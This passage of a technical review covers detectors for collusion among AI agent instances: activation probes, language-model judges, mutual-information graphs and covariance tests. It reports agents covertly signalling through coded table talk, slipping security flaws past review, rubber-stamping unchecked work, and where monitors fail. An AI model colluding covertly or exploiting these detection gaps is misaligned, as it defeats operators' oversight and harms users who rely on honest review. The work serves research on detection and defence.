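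They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of one agent's activations, to separate colluders from honest agents. They then combined the four agents' scores in several ways, such as taking the highest score or subtracting the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest. One method measured how similar the agents' activations were, without using the probe.

The hardest test for transcript readers is a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and signals the count to a partner through ordinary table talk, using a code agreed in private. The test included 20 games with collusion and 20 without. Language-model judges given no examples of the code could not separate the two groups. Even with examples from the committee task, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 collusive games. With no training on blackjack, the best activation method on each of four open-weight models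 reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00.

The best method differed between models, and choosing it required labelled results. On GPT-OSS-20B, the similarity of activations gave 0.99, while the difference between the upper and lower pairs of scores gave 0.40, which is worse than chance. The perfect detection reported at a 1% false-alarm rate is based on few games. One false alarm in 20 honest games is a rate of 5%, so we cannot tell from these data how the detector would perform in a fleet that tolerates one false alarm in a thousand.

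Results were weaker on six other kinds of task, such as sneaking a security flaw through code review or manipulating stock recommendations.

| Model | Best average AUROC, six other tasks | Best AUROC, blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (three tasks) | 0.72 | 0.99 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate on these tasks, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B detected only 38% of collusion runs. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. Taking the highest score on the same tasks with Qwen3-32B gave an AUROC of 0.51 with two colluders among eight agents, compared with 0.84 among four.

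Rose and colleagues also tested the probes on collusion that nobody had requested. Pairs of agents had to check each other's work, but a system fault prevented them from sending enough information to do so, and some approved the work anyway. The agents openly mentioned the collusion in only two of the 229 collusive rounds. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best reached 0.73. Probes trained on instructed collusion may therefore miss collusion that arises without instruction.

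### Instruction or decision?

Mohsin and Rahman (2026) offer an explanation in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* In the original benchmark, every colluder had a secret instruction and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. They added agents that received the same instruction but refused it. A probe trained with the published method did not distinguish these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46).

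Including refusers in the training data raised the AUROC to 1.00. But when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and recomputed the activations, the AUROC fell to 0.61. Part of the drop could be because the removal gave the probe inputs unlike those it was trained on. A probe trained on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen freely kept an AUROC of 0.73, so the activations contain some information about the decision itself. That probe caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

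Detection also depends on when the test is run. After the vote, a rule that looked for votes for the colluders' option scored 0.990, and language-model judges scored 0.97. Before the vote, the rule had no votes to check, and the judges' score fell to 0.67. No judge could have done well at that stage, because in 57% of attempts none of the colluders had yet argued for their option in public.

A fleet operator also has to distinguish instances that receive an instruction from those that act on it. If 500 instances receive the same malicious instruction and half of them refuse, an outlier in their activations may reflect only the shared text. Detecting that text would still be useful, but it would not identify the instances that acted on the instruction. Planted tests should therefore include instances that receive an instruction and refuse it.

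### Links between pairs of instances

An operator can also look for connections between individual instances instead of one pattern across the fleet. The operator estimates the mutual information between every pair of instances, which measures how much knowing one instance's behaviour reduces uncertainty about the other's. Pairs with high values become the edges of a graph, and a dense cluster suggests a coordinated group.

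Mutual information between two features can reveal links that leave their covariance unchanged. For example, one instance's pauses might vary more in length whenever another instance is busy, while their average length stays the same. But pairwise mutual information can't detect rules that involve three features at once, like the product rule described earlier, because no two of those features depend on each other when considered alone.

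When a faint signal is spread over many instances, each pair contains too little evidence to detect it. In the earlier example of 10,000 instances and 10,000 time windows, a shared time course shifts each instance by 0.02 standard deviations per window. PCA detects this signal easily because it is at twice the threshold. But any two instances have a correlation of only 0.0004, which for Gaussian data corresponds to a mutual information of 0.00000008 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information). Chance alone gives an average estimate of about 0.00005 nats, roughly 600 times as large. The graph would also require about 50 million such estimates. Pairwise methods therefore suit strong links within small groups better than weak links across a whole fleet.

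### What each detector needs

| Detector | What it needs beyond pooled logs | What it can detect that a covariance test on logs may miss |
|---|---|---|
| *EigenTrack* | Activations, labelled outputs | Problems within a single output |
| Collusion probes | Activations, labelled examples of collusion | Collusion among a few agents with innocent-looking messages |
| Language-model judge | Readable transcripts, often examples of what to look for | Suspicious meaning in one conversation |
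| Mutual-information graph | Enough matched observations of every pair | Strong links of any shape between two instances |

A covariance test needs no labelled examples and no access to activations, so a company can run it on a fleet of another developer's models. It can respond to behaviour that nobody has thought to label, as long as the features record it. Its null distribution and power are known for the plain model, and the operator can check both with artificial tables and planted signals.

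The approaches can also work together, because a probe supplies a direction chosen in advance, which a covariance test lacks. Suppose 10% of 10,000 instances share a hidden behaviour that raises their probe scores by 0.3 standard deviations. No individual score would look unusual, but the fleet's average would rise by three standard errors. To detect the behaviour, PCA on 1,000 log features would need a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations in the same instances.

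This comparison assumes that the probe responds to the behaviour and that its usual average stays constant. Mohsin and Rahman found the second assumption fragile. A threshold set on honest conversations no longer gave the intended false-alarm rate when the prompts were worded differently. The operator would therefore have to recalibrate the probe whenever a shared prompt changed.
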